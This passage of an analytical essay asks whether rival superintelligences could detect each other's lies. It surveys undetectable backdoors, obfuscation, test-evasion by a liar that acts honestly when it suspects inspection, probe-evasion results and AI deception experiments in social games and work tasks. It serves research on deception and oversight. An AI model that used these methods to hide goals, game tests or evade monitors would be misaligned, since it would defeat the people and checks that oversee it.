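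Agarwal's main example is a simple system with a threshold between 0 and 1. Given a number, it answers 1 if the number is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those two values, so a checker that asks about 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both. To avoid passing the misaligned system, it has to reject the aligned one too. But this checker sees only answers. An inspector who reads the file can find the threshold in one step if the owner has written it there as a plain number.

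### Minds built to hide something

An owner can also do the opposite and rewrite a program so that it works as before but its code reveals as little as possible, which cryptographers call obfuscation. Ideally, someone holding the code would learn nothing more than they could learn by running it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program. They also defined a weaker goal, that if two programs of the same size always behave identically, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 that this weaker goal is achievable under well-studied cryptographic assumptions. The known methods are still far too inefficient for practical use (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*), but superintelligences might find better ones.

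The guarantee covers only programs that always behave alike, and a rival has no reason to care which of them it faces. Research on backdoors comes closer to the case of a hidden goal. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a system that appears only when the system receives a particular input, the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a contest in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. For a defender with limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning the system's function from examples, but it is impossible if the system comes from a class of programs rich enough to support obfuscation. A superintelligence that wrote its own code could presumably use such a class.

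*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known results on hiding tampering in a model. In its main example, a bank hires a firm to train a program for deciding on loans. The program performs well in every test the bank runs, but the firm can get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, it could not in any reasonable time find an application on which the tampered program differs from the honest one, whatever kind of model is used. If the bank also has the complete network and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can find the tampering, but only for a few simple kinds of network. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution,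 so they would not apply to an inspector that knew one.

Bogdanov and colleagues go further for a narrow class of networks, in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the remaining layers neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much. Their backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power who examined every number in the network could barely do better than guess whether someone had tampered with it. Honest networks of this class also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them quickly, so the main difference is that the trainer of a tampered network knows how to find them.

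This limits the argument that a hidden goal must leave traces in a mind's files, because here the trigger has to come from someone outside who holds the secret. Once the thumbtack AI has shut down, it can't produce the trigger itself, so it would need an accomplice in a hidden reserve or a machine that sends the message on a set date. Without either, the backdoor is useless after the handover. The danger is greater while both AIs are still running, or if one of them contributes a finished component to the successor.

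Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a remedy that suits a jointly built successor. Their method of planting backdoors in fully visible networks alters only the random numbers with which training begins, so the inspecting party could supply those numbers, or both parties could generate them together. The trainer would then have to prove that it carried out the agreed training. This remedy would not help with a mind whose training ended long ago. It also assumes that both sides know how to train the successor, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider the case where one side provides the expertise much harder.

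A liar can't hide behaviour by just any method. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor that enters a network only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as harmless. The network has to learn the rule that separates them, so an inspector with full access and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the inspector to learn, it is also too hard for the network, and the backdoor doesn't work.

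Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The success of the attack and of the inspector's reconstruction rose together when the key was simple, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The inspector still needs examples of the trigger, which a careful attacker would make rare. The result would apply to a goal that an AI had learned only from examples, but it does not cover an owner who edits the network's parameters directly, as a superintelligence preparing its own mind could.

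### Code written to be checked

The results that favour inspectors assume a cooperative author. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the recipient states a rule, such as that the program must never touch certain parts of memory, and the author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. Finding the proof may be hard, but a small, simple program can check it, so the recipient need not trust the author.

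Programmers already use a version of this. According to a reply to the forum post on Rice's theorem, every program that passes the built-in checks in languages such as Idris and Coq is certain to stop. The checks also reject some programs that would stop, so programmers have to rewrite those in a form that passes. CSER notes that researchers have formally verified an operating system.

Interactive proofs let a checker with little computing power test a claim by a far more powerful prover. A common illustration uses two balls that look identical to a colour-blind checker. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The checker holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the prover whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always tell, but if they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being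 right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous time. This covers some questions about whether a finite system will always behave as it should. But the theorem assumes a prover that can find the answer, however long that takes. The thumbtack AI is no more powerful than the paperclip AI, so it could not work out a proof for a tangled mind either. It would have to write its own code so that the proof was easy to find.

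### When unreadable code counts against its owner

An honest party has a reason to write its code like that, because it wants its rival to believe it. Instead of trying to read whatever it receives, the inspector can therefore set a standard that honest minds are able to meet and treat a mind that doesn't meet it with suspicion. *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a forum discussion, describes how this works for software. A checker either confirms that a program is secure or reports that it cannot confirm this. A program that can't be confirmed may still be secure, but its author is expected to revise it until the checker can confirm it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar lesson from Rice's theorem. It argues that developers should build AI systems whose design guarantees alignment,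 because no test can establish it afterwards for an arbitrary system.

Suppose the paperclip AI initially thinks its rival equally likely to be honest or lying. It asks for a proof that no liar could produce, and the thumbtack AI fails to supply one. If 80 per cent of honest minds could have supplied it, the chance that the thumbtack AI is lying rises from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent. If only 10 per cent could have, it rises to about 53 per cent, and the paperclip AI has learned almost nothing. So unreadable code counts against its owner only to the extent that honest minds can make themselves readable. An inspector that rejected every mind without a proof would have a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. (Whether a party that could supply evidence would choose to is a separate matter.)

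Becoming readable may weaken an AI. Suppose the paperclip AI has to give up some ability to become a legible agent, and this lowers its chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.6 − *x*. If merger weights follow the odds, it gets 0.6 − *x* from a merger. If it stays unreadable and the two sides fight, war is worth 0.5 to it, so it should rebuild itself only if *x* is less than 0.1. If the thumbtack AI has to give up a similar amount of ability, the odds between them may hardly change, although both would be weaker against any third party. Nobody knows how large *x* would be for a superintelligence, but Leskelä's doubts about readable designs imply that it could be large.

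Some minds might be honest but unable to prove it with a reasonable amount of effort. For an ordinary neural network, guilt can be easier to prove than innocence. An inspector that finds one input on which the network would betray its partner can prove this by running the network on that input. An innocent owner has to show that no such input exists, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every network. If the mind developed over centuries of training, its owner may not understand it any better than the inspector does.

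A proof checker also cannot handle the statement "this AI values paperclips" as it stands. Someone first has to define a paperclip, and a program works with sensor signals rather than paperclips themselves. The thumbtack AI could perhaps prove that it always chooses the plan that a certain part of its code scores highest. Proving that the score tracks the number of thumbtacks in the world would be much harder, because that depends on its sensors and on everything between them and the thumbtacks.

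Claims about bargaining are easier to formalize. The owner of a simple negotiating program could prove that it accepts any merger weight above 0.3, which is a claim about its outputs. But the proof would not show what the thumbtack AI would have settled for before it wrote the program.

A proof also covers a mind only as it is now, and a superintelligence can change itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. On this account, a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. A more capable inspector would not help, because anything able to audit a general AI is itself a general AI and needs an auditor too. If so, the arbitrator Leskelä proposes would also need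 an arbitrator.

These are strong claims for a single-author preprint, and the central one extends Rice's theorem, so it has the same limitation. It rules out a method that can handle every self-changing mind, but a particular mind could still adopt only changes for which it has a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code as a sacrifice because a system that uses it gives up generality, speed of checking or an exact guarantee. Two negotiators could give up generality for a while, because they need to stay the same only until they shut down. Their successor would have to keep its goals for as long as it exists, and might have to forgo some improvements it could not prove safe.

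### Asking a copy

An inspector could instead run a copy of its rival and lead the copy to believe that the merger is over and a hidden weapon is within reach. But a liar that expected inspection would behave honestly whenever it suspected a test, and wait for evidence that the situation was real.

Uncertainty can also help the inspector, because a liar that can never be sure its opportunity is real may never act. The thumbtack AI gets 0.4 from the merger. If it really has the chance to betray its partner, it could gain the other 0.6. If it is a copy under test, the betrayal exposes the real thumbtack AI, whose share falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If *q* is the probability that the situation is real, betrayal has a positive expected gain when 0.6*q* is greater than 0.1(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 1/7. A thumbtack AI that expected the paperclip AI to run more than six perfectly convincing tests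 for every real opportunity would therefore stay honest, even after a real handover.

But the tests have to be perfectly convincing, and the thumbtack AI can choose what would convince it. It might act only after it sees the answer to a calculation that no inspector could finish before the merger, or a signed message that only it knew how to produce. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an inspector who can only run a system may have no practical way to find the input that sets it off.

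The inspector also has the copy's code, though, and an honest mind doesn't need to let an unexplained calculation decide how it treats its partners. The paperclip AI could demand that the thumbtack AI remove any such dependence or prove it harmless. It could also pause the copy during a test and examine how the copy reached its decision. Both require code readable enough for the inspector to recognise a suspicious dependence, so simulation can supplement a readability standard but cannot replace it.

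### Minds without a separate goal

All this assumes that a mind has goals someone could find if its owner cooperated. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs are convenient examples because their goals are simple. The forum post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* describes it as increasingly plausible that AIs will not have explicit utility functions. In that case, saying that AIs could merge their goals is not much better than saying that people could. The post compares AIs reading each other's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

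An AI of this kind could misreport its values without lying. Suppose training rewarded the thumbtack AI for making thumbtacks and for bargaining hard. It may sincerely report that it wants thumbtacks and could never accept less than 70 per cent, although it would accept 40 per cent if the alternative were war. Lie detectors, including those built for current models, generally look for a difference between what a system states and what it believes, and here there would be none. The inspector would have to predict what the AI would actually choose, which is harder.

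Competition could favour some of these mistakes, because an AI that sincerely overstates its demands may get better terms, at the other side's expense, than one that knows its own limits. A mistake about what the AI wants to create hurts mainly the AI itself, because the successor will spend its share of the universe on the wrong thing.

Dai's expectation that AIs with separable goals would outcompete the others, because they could merge, depends on two conditions. First, the separable AIs have to be nearly as intelligent as the others, and Dai said only that he saw no clear reason why they wouldn't be. Second, there has to be enough competition for the separable AIs to win. Among thousands of AIs on one planet, those that could merge might soon dominate. But the paperclip and thumbtack AIs each developed alone in a galaxy, without competition that would have eliminated a mind with inseparable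 goals.

An AI whose goals are tangled up with the rest of its mind could still rebuild itself to separate them before it met a rival, though it would first have to work out which of its tendencies were goals and which were habits or mistakes. Rebuilding would also let a dishonest AI adopt whichever version of its goals would do best in the negotiations.

### Superintelligences that check one another

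*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes a scheme for mutual inspection that depends heavily on its assumptions. Several very different superintelligences, unable to talk to people or directly to one another, judge whether each other's values are good for humans. Each can modify itself, with the others' approval, until it considers itself aligned. It then submits a proof in ordinary language that it is aligned, along with a description of its hardware and software collected by outside monitors. The others vote on the proof without seeing one another's votes. A superintelligence leaves its box if it has a good reputation and several others with good reputations accept its proof.

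The votes replace a proof checker, which could not handle ordinary language. Negozio compares the method to one a professor might use when students claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each which tyre was flat. Honest students will agree, while liars who have not prepared an answer probably won't. The protocol likewise looks for the largest group of superintelligences whose votes tend to agree, and treats that group's majority opinion as the truth.

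Negozio proves that this method identifies the honest members with high probability. Suppose there are ten superintelligences and the honest ones independently err on 10 per cent of votes. Two honest ones then agree on 82 per cent of votes, because both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. By the theorem, the chance of correctly identifying the honest group after 200 votes is almost 99 per cent.

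The proof assumes that any pair that includes a liar agrees exactly half the time. The liars can't communicate, and Negozio argues that they could adopt infinitely many false definitions of alignment. But each vote has only two possible answers, so six liars could separately decide to always vote against the truth. They would agree with each other every time and outnumber the four honest members, and the protocol would treat their opinion as the truth. A more careful liar could vote honestly 95 per cent of the time and lie only on the votes that mattered. It would agree with each honest member on 86 per cent of votes, which is more often than the honest members agree with each other.

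The protocol has other weak points. Negozio assumes that someone can make the superintelligences truly different and keep them isolated, and leaves both problems to others. The monitors have to describe each mind accurately. The judges have to mean the same thing by "aligned", and Negozio bases this assumption on a conjecture that intelligent agents' opinions converge on the truth as their intelligence grows. Hidden messages are another risk. Negozio offers a large reward for reporting them and terminates the sender, but treats undetected messages as harmless because nobody has received them. But the intended reader might detect a message and not report it.

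Two negotiators could not use the protocol, because they would have only one pair of votes to compare and no larger group to settle a disagreement. They would also have no outside monitors to vouch for the descriptions of their minds, and each would be voting on a claim that affected its own share of the universe.

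## What experiments on current AI systems show about lying and catching lies

Proofs about programs limit what inspection can achieve, but they do not give a detection rate for any actual pair of minds. Researchers have begun to measure something close to such a rate in games and other tests where language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, lie to each other. An inspector can judge a model by what it writes or by the numbers inside it while it writes, and inspectors who look inside have done much better so far.

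### Judging by conversation

Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, had four early models write misleading arguments about exam answers and judge one another's, in all 16 pairings. GPT-3.5 judged about 70 per cent of answers correctly without the arguments and about 20 per cent after reading them. More capable models resisted only slightly better. All four models are now obsolete, and later studies use games in which both sides have something to win.

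In the game Among Us, two impostors hide among five crewmates. The crewmates do chores around a map while the impostors secretly kill them, and at meetings everyone discusses who is guilty and votes someone out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of a text version with 18 language models. They rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76 per cent of games, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91 per cent.

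Models trained by trial and error to reason through problems, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated much higher as impostors than the other models. As crewmates, they did about as well as smaller models without that training. In a separate set of 400 games between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4, Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

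The detection rating depends partly on how efficiently a model works, because crewmates can also win by finishing their chores and lose if the game reaches 50 steps. The study also compares each model with the average, so a model that looks better at deceiving than at detecting might still lose as an impostor against copies of itself playing as crewmates.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B played both sides, and the crewmates won about 49 per cent of games. That result reflects the game's rules as well as the model's skill at lying and catching lies. A third impostor or a longer list of chores would shift it without changing anyone's skill. The impostors relied heavily on deception. When the researchers adjusted the impostors' internal activity to make them more honest, the crewmates won about 95 per cent of games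 with one method and 80 per cent with another.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that AI impostors in 1,100 social deduction games mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that this rarely improved their win rate. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which uses a three-dimensional version of the game where players can also deceive by how they move, cites a 2023 study in which stronger models deceived better mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. A negotiator that equivocated would give its rival no false statement to catch, so the rival would have to press for definite answers.

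*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) describes a game with ten players, three of them traitors. Each night the traitors remove a faithful player, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The same model played all ten players, so liar and detector were equally capable. With GPT-4o, 93 per cent of traitors survived to the end, and only 10 per cent of the faithful players' votes went to a traitor. With DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini, 33 per cent of traitors survived, and about 55 per cent of the faithful players' votes went to a traitor.

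In the first vote, three of a faithful player's eight possible targets are traitors, so a random vote is right 37.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's faithful players did much worse, which suggests the traitors talked them into suspecting one another. Curvo concludes that deception may improve faster than detection as models advance. But he tested only three models, with ten games each, and calls the results preliminary. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, so the gap may come from something particular to GPT-4o.

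Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, with up to 14 models in each of four games. They rated every model as a deceiver and as an inspector, and compared both ratings with its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Game | Deceiver's task | Inspector's task | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
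| Mafia | One hidden killer avoids being voted out | Five villagers find the killer | Inspector |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, with one of two debaters defending a false answer | Pick the true answer | Inspector (debaters hardly change) |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Flag the program | Deceiver |
| Wargames | Play an AI trying to escape its developer | Play the monitor trying to stop it | Inspector (deceivers hardly change) |

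These slopes determine how the odds shift as two equally capable systems improve together. If the ratings of deceiver and inspector are *E*ᴴ and *E*ᴳ, the inspector wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)). Suppose the two ratings start equal, and each extra point of general ability adds 1 point to the inspector's rating and half a point to the deceiver's. After both systems gain 400 points of general ability, the inspector is 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time. After 800, it wins 91 per cent. If the slopes are swapped, the inspector wins 24 per cent of the time after a gain of 400 points and 9 per cent after 800.

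The balance between concealment and scrutiny moved towards the inspector in three of the games and towards the deceiver in Backdoor Code. In that game, the inspector has the advantage when two equally capable models are weak, but according to the fitted lines, the deceiver has it when they are strong. However, stronger models were no better at writing backdoors that escaped notice, only more likely to write one that worked at all. The rules also penalise a missed backdoor but not a false alarm, so an inspector that flagged every program would never lose.

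General ability helped the inspector more in Mafia but the deceiver more in Among Us, although the games are similar. The choice of models may explain the difference, because the impostors' advantage came from reasoning models, and Engels and colleagues tested none. The number of liars may matter too, since the Mafia killer works alone, while impostors have a partner who can back up their story. Curvo's traitors also always voted together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that other numbers of players could change the trend.

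### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and flags a lie if the total is high. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers.

Studies of lie-detection probes usually report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half the lies when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers.

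Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried probes on Phi-4's Among Us games and got AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, even with probes trained on unrelated questions. The probes separated impostors from crewmates far more reliably than the players did. But the study's deception labels nearly coincide with the impostor role, so the probes may detect that the model was told to be an impostor, whether or not it is lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates role from lying with a test set that sorts statements from the game by the speaker's role and by whether the statement is false. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had to create all 1,616 examples of lying crewmates by instructing the model to assert a particular falsehood.

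Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar trained the probes on factual questions that the model answered after being told to be honest or to lie, then asked for the answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a child.

| Gemma 3 model | AUROC on ordinary answers | Average AUROC across eight styles |
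|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The probes were nearly perfect on ordinary answers, but one did no better than guessing when the largest model was asked to talk like a pirate. Kumar argues that the probes had learned surface differences between honest and dishonest answers, and that larger models erase those differences because they follow style instructions more faithfully. When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the new probes averaged 0.979 on the other four styles for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. He concludes that the probes were fragile on larger models because their training data was narrow.

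That conclusion may be too strong. The second experiment on the 27-billion-parameter model used a probe on a different layer, and a probe trained there without the extra styles still averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles. Changing the layer therefore seems to account for most of the recovery, and broader training data for the last 0.06. Either way, an inspector would need to know in advance which layer to probe and what to vary in the training data.

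Two of Kumar's other results matter more for a negotiation. In 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes flagged these as readily as real lies, so they may have detected only the instruction to lie. Probes also transferred badly between kinds of lie. On the largest model, a probe trained on simple factual lies scored 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own beliefs, which means it usually ranked lies below honest answers.

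Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a measure called residual rank, which requires no labelled lies. The activations in one layer form a grid, which a standard calculation breaks into patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. Residual rank is 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(the sum of all the strengths), so it is high when many patterns besides the top eight are active. To check that the measure did not simply detect wrong answers, Nyoma trained one small model to give wrong answers only after a trigger, and another to always give the same wrong answers. Residual rank was more than twice as high in the first model, which had also learned the right answers.

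Nyoma then told two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, that they could win a game by making the user believe something false. The models invented their own lies, and residual rank separated every lie from a truthful answer about the same fact. It still did so when Nyoma told the models to make the lie sound natural so that the user would suspect nothing. Residual rank rose in this second test, but the added instruction also made the prompt longer, which can raise residual rank by itself, so Nyoma does not claim that hiding a lie makes it easier to detect.

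These tests covered 24 facts for Qwen and 11 for Phi-3-mini. Even with eleven successes out of eleven, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 24 per cent. Nyoma's most striking claim is that the measure can tell which of two answers is the lie without any labels. This requires an honest answer to the same question for comparison, which an inspector in a merger would not have. Without such pairs, the measure partly confused lies with uncertainty in the smallest of the instruction-following models.

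Kumar's and Nyoma's results are compatible because the two studies tested different things. In Kumar's study, changing the style altered the activations for honest and lying answers alike, and the probe had learned to rely on features that the change removed. Nyoma's measure was not trained on examples of lies, so it had not learned to rely on such features. A model told to hide a lie can choose its words carefully, but it probably can't rearrange its activations on request. Nyoma also tested models only up to 7 billion parameters and did not vary the style, while Kumar's probes failed completely only at 27 billion. In both studies, the prompt supplied the intent to deceive, and that may be part of what the detectors picked up.

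Neither experiment had a model train itself to hide. For Nyoma, the important open question is whether a model could learn to suppress the signal without losing the knowledge behind it. Kumar cites a 2025 experiment by Gupta and Jenner that comes closer to testing this. It used reinforcement learning to push a model to keep deceiving while lowering its score on a probe, and the score fell to chance. According to Kumar, nobody has tested whether a new probe trained on the altered model would find the lies again. This matters for negotiators because the inspector would build its detector after the liar had finished preparing.

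A detector is also easier to escape if it tracks a by-product of lying that the liar does not need. Attempts to change behaviour through these signals have had mixed results. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found internal features that identified deception well, but adjusting them did not make impostors more honest. Nyoma took the direction that distinguished lies and added it to an honest model's activations, but the model told no plausible lie in eight attempts. However, the honesty adjustment that raised the crewmates' win rate to 95 per cent seems to have acted on something that impostors need.

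### Equal ability and unequal honesty

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, studied how often AIs deceive, not whether anyone could catch them. They gave nine recent models 1,532 work tasks, each in a neutral version and a version that added a reward, a threat, weak checks or conflicting goals. An AI judge with access to the facts decided whether the model had misrepresented them, and it agreed with human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

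On long tasks, GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol had similar capability scores, but under temptation GLM 5.3-Flash deceived in 94 per cent of cases and GPT 5.6-Sol in 48 per cent. More capable models generally deceived less when using tools and slightly more when coding. So the paperclip AI could not infer from its rival's ability how likely the rival was to lie.

Good behaviour when nothing was at stake was also a poor guide to behaviour under temptation. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 per cent of neutral cases and in nearly 100 per cent when the task supplied a motive or an opportunity. This supports Leskelä's doubts about reputation as assurance. It also gives an inspector a reason to tempt a copy of its rival, although the temptation must not be too obvious. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 one inducement, it deceived in 58.7 per cent of cases and refused outright in 24.2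 per cent. With four at once, it deceived in 19.3 per cent and refused in 57.0 per cent. Its reasoning often contained safety warnings, so it may have recognised that it was being tested.

### What carries over to superintelligences

The variation between games probably carries over to superintelligent negotiators, because it comes partly from the tasks themselves. Finding a killer among six players takes different skills from finding a flaw in a program, and nothing suggests that these skills would converge at higher levels of ability. Looking inside a mind should also still help if that mind has not prepared for inspection, and two AIs that exchanged copies of themselves could run many tests besides probes.

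But a probe needs examples of the rival's lies. The paperclip AI could collect some by asking the copy about events that both sides had observed. A probe trained on those lies may well fail on a claim such as "I would fight for anything less than 70 per cent", given how badly Kumar's probes transferred. The secrets in these experiments are also simple, usually a hidden role or a known fact, while a negotiator's minimum acceptable merger weight may be a number it has never stated, even to itself.

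The accuracy of the internal detectors is the result least likely to carry over to superintelligent negotiators. None of these models had designed its own mind to resist inspection or had long to prepare, and most lied because an instruction or a game required it. Gupta and Jenner's result suggests that even modest preparation can defeat a known probe. The effect of preparation on detection from conversation is harder to predict, because the inspector could also prepare.

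The range of ability is narrow too. Engels and colleagues' strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83 per cent of the time. Extending the study's trend lines to superintelligence means assuming that they continue far beyond this range. The study's model of skill allows for a ceiling above which further ability no longer helps. If both sides reached their ceilings, the detection rate would stop changing, at a level we can't predict from these experiments.

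### An experiment closer to the question

A more direct test would pit matched pairs of models against each other across a wide range of ability and let both models prepare. Each pair would divide a prize, and each model would have a private number, such as the smallest share it would accept. Overstating that number could win a model a larger share, but nobody would tell it to lie. *DECEPEVAL* shows that models with similar general scores can differ greatly in how they deceive, so they would need to be matched carefully. Using two copies of the same model would avoid this problem, and comparing those pairs with pairs from different developers would show how much easier it is for a model to read a copy of itself.

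Before the bargaining, each model could spend a fixed budget retraining itself or editing its parameters. The inspector would then receive a copy of its rival and an equal budget for building detectors, without knowing how the rival had prepared. Some models would have to be honest so that the experiment could measure a false-alarm rate. They would also have to be free to prepare, since an honest negotiator might modify itself to be easier to read. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes many runs. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 2,000 honest negotiations would produce about 20 false alarms, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.6 and 1.4 per cent.

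Researchers would hold the false-alarm rate constant and plot the detection rate against ability. They should vary the preparation budget separately, because a detection rate that rises with ability at a fixed budget might fall if the budget also grew.

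## Whether rivals would agree to be inspected

Suppose inspection works, so that the thumbtack AI can give the paperclip AI an account of its strength and goals that no liar could copy, and the paperclip AI can check it without error. The thumbtack AI would still have to decide whether to share it. It may refuse if it expects worse terms once its rival knows the truth, and the paperclip AI would then have to work out what the refusal means.

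### What silence gives away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that refusing inspection often gains nothing. Suppose a thumbtack AI has a strength of 1, 2 or 3, and a paperclip AI thinks the three equally likely. The paperclip AI will grant it a merger weight of 10 per cent for each point of strength, using its best estimate of that strength if it has no proof. The thumbtack AI can prove its strength or stay silent, but it can't prove anything false.

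If the thumbtack AI would stay silent whatever its strength, the best estimate of its strength is 2 and its weight is 20 per cent. But an AI of strength 3 can get 30 per cent by proving its strength, so it does. A silent AI must then have strength 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, and gets 15 per cent. An AI of strength 2 therefore also proves its strength and gets 20 per cent. Only an AI of strength 1 would still be silent, and it gets 10 per cent, the same as if it had proved its strength. Economists call this unravelling. The paperclip AI learns the thumbtack AI's strength without forcing anyone to submit to inspection, and the same reasoning works with a thousand levels of strength.

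The paperclip AI has to know that its rival could have produced the proof. Disclosure also depends on what each party wants its rival to believe. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, cite a general condition that Jeanne Hagenbach and colleagues proved. If we draw an arrow from each possible kind of party to every other kind it would like to pass for, and the arrows never form a loop, everyone discloses. When the parties are only haggling over weights, all the arrows point towards greater strength, so they form no loop. But a strong AI planning a surprise attack might want to look weak, while a weak one still wants to look strong. Those two arrows form a loop, so disclosure is no longer guaranteed.

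Unravelling can also stop partway. If proving its strength reduces the thumbtack AI's payoff by the equivalent of 6 percentage points, an AI of strength 3 still proves it, because it keeps 24 per cent. An AI of strength 2 would keep only 14, which is less than the 15 it gets if it and an AI of strength 1 both stay silent. If proof reduced the payoff by more than 15 points, nobody would disclose anything. For a superintelligence, the main burden might be rebuilding itself in a form that others can read.

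Some AIs may also be unable to prove their strength, perhaps because their minds are too tangled. Suppose this is true of half the AIs at each level of strength, and that those able to prove a strength of 2 or 3 do so. The paperclip AI's best estimate for a silent AI is then 1.75. Weak AIs therefore gain by staying silent, because the paperclip AI can't tell them apart from stronger ones that have no proof.

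| Strength | No proof possible | Proof is free | Proof costs 6 points | Half have proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% with proof, 17.5% without |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 24% | 30% with proof, 17.5% without |

An AI of strength 3 that cannot prove its strength gets little more than half the weight it would get if it could. If war is worth more to it than 17.5 per cent, it will fight, even though it is honest and its rival is reasoning correctly.

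### Proof that shows a rival where to strike

Disclosure can also make a party easier to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, in which a country can't prove its military strength without letting inspectors see its weak point. Two AIs could face the same problem if one couldn't prove its strength without showing the other its weak point.

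The thumbtack AI would win a war with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The paperclip AI thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival is strong, and makes a single offer. The thumbtack AI also has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. If the paperclip AI attacked the right place, it would gain 0.05 and its rival would lose 0.05. It would lose 0.1 by attacking the wrong place, so it won't guess.

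A weak thumbtack AI will accept a weight of 0.3, but a strong one will hold out for 0.5. If the paperclip AI offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 three times out of four and otherwise gets a war worth 0.3 to it, for an average of 0.6. It therefore offers 0.3, which leads to war if the thumbtack AI is strong.

The strong AI could prevent this war by submitting to inspection, after which the paperclip AI would offer 0.5. But war is also worth 0.5 to the strong AI, and inspection would expose its weak spot, lowering its payoff by 0.05. So it stays silent and they fight, although both would have preferred a settlement that gave thumbtacks any weight between 0.5 and 0.7.

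The weak spot deters the strong AI from disclosing only because disclosure offered it so little to begin with. Without the weak spot, the strong AI would have been no worse off for disclosing, but hardly better off, because the paperclip AI makes the offers and would give it no more than it expects from war. A party that wants its rival to be open has to promise the rival more than war is worth to it.

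### A weapon that works only while it is secret

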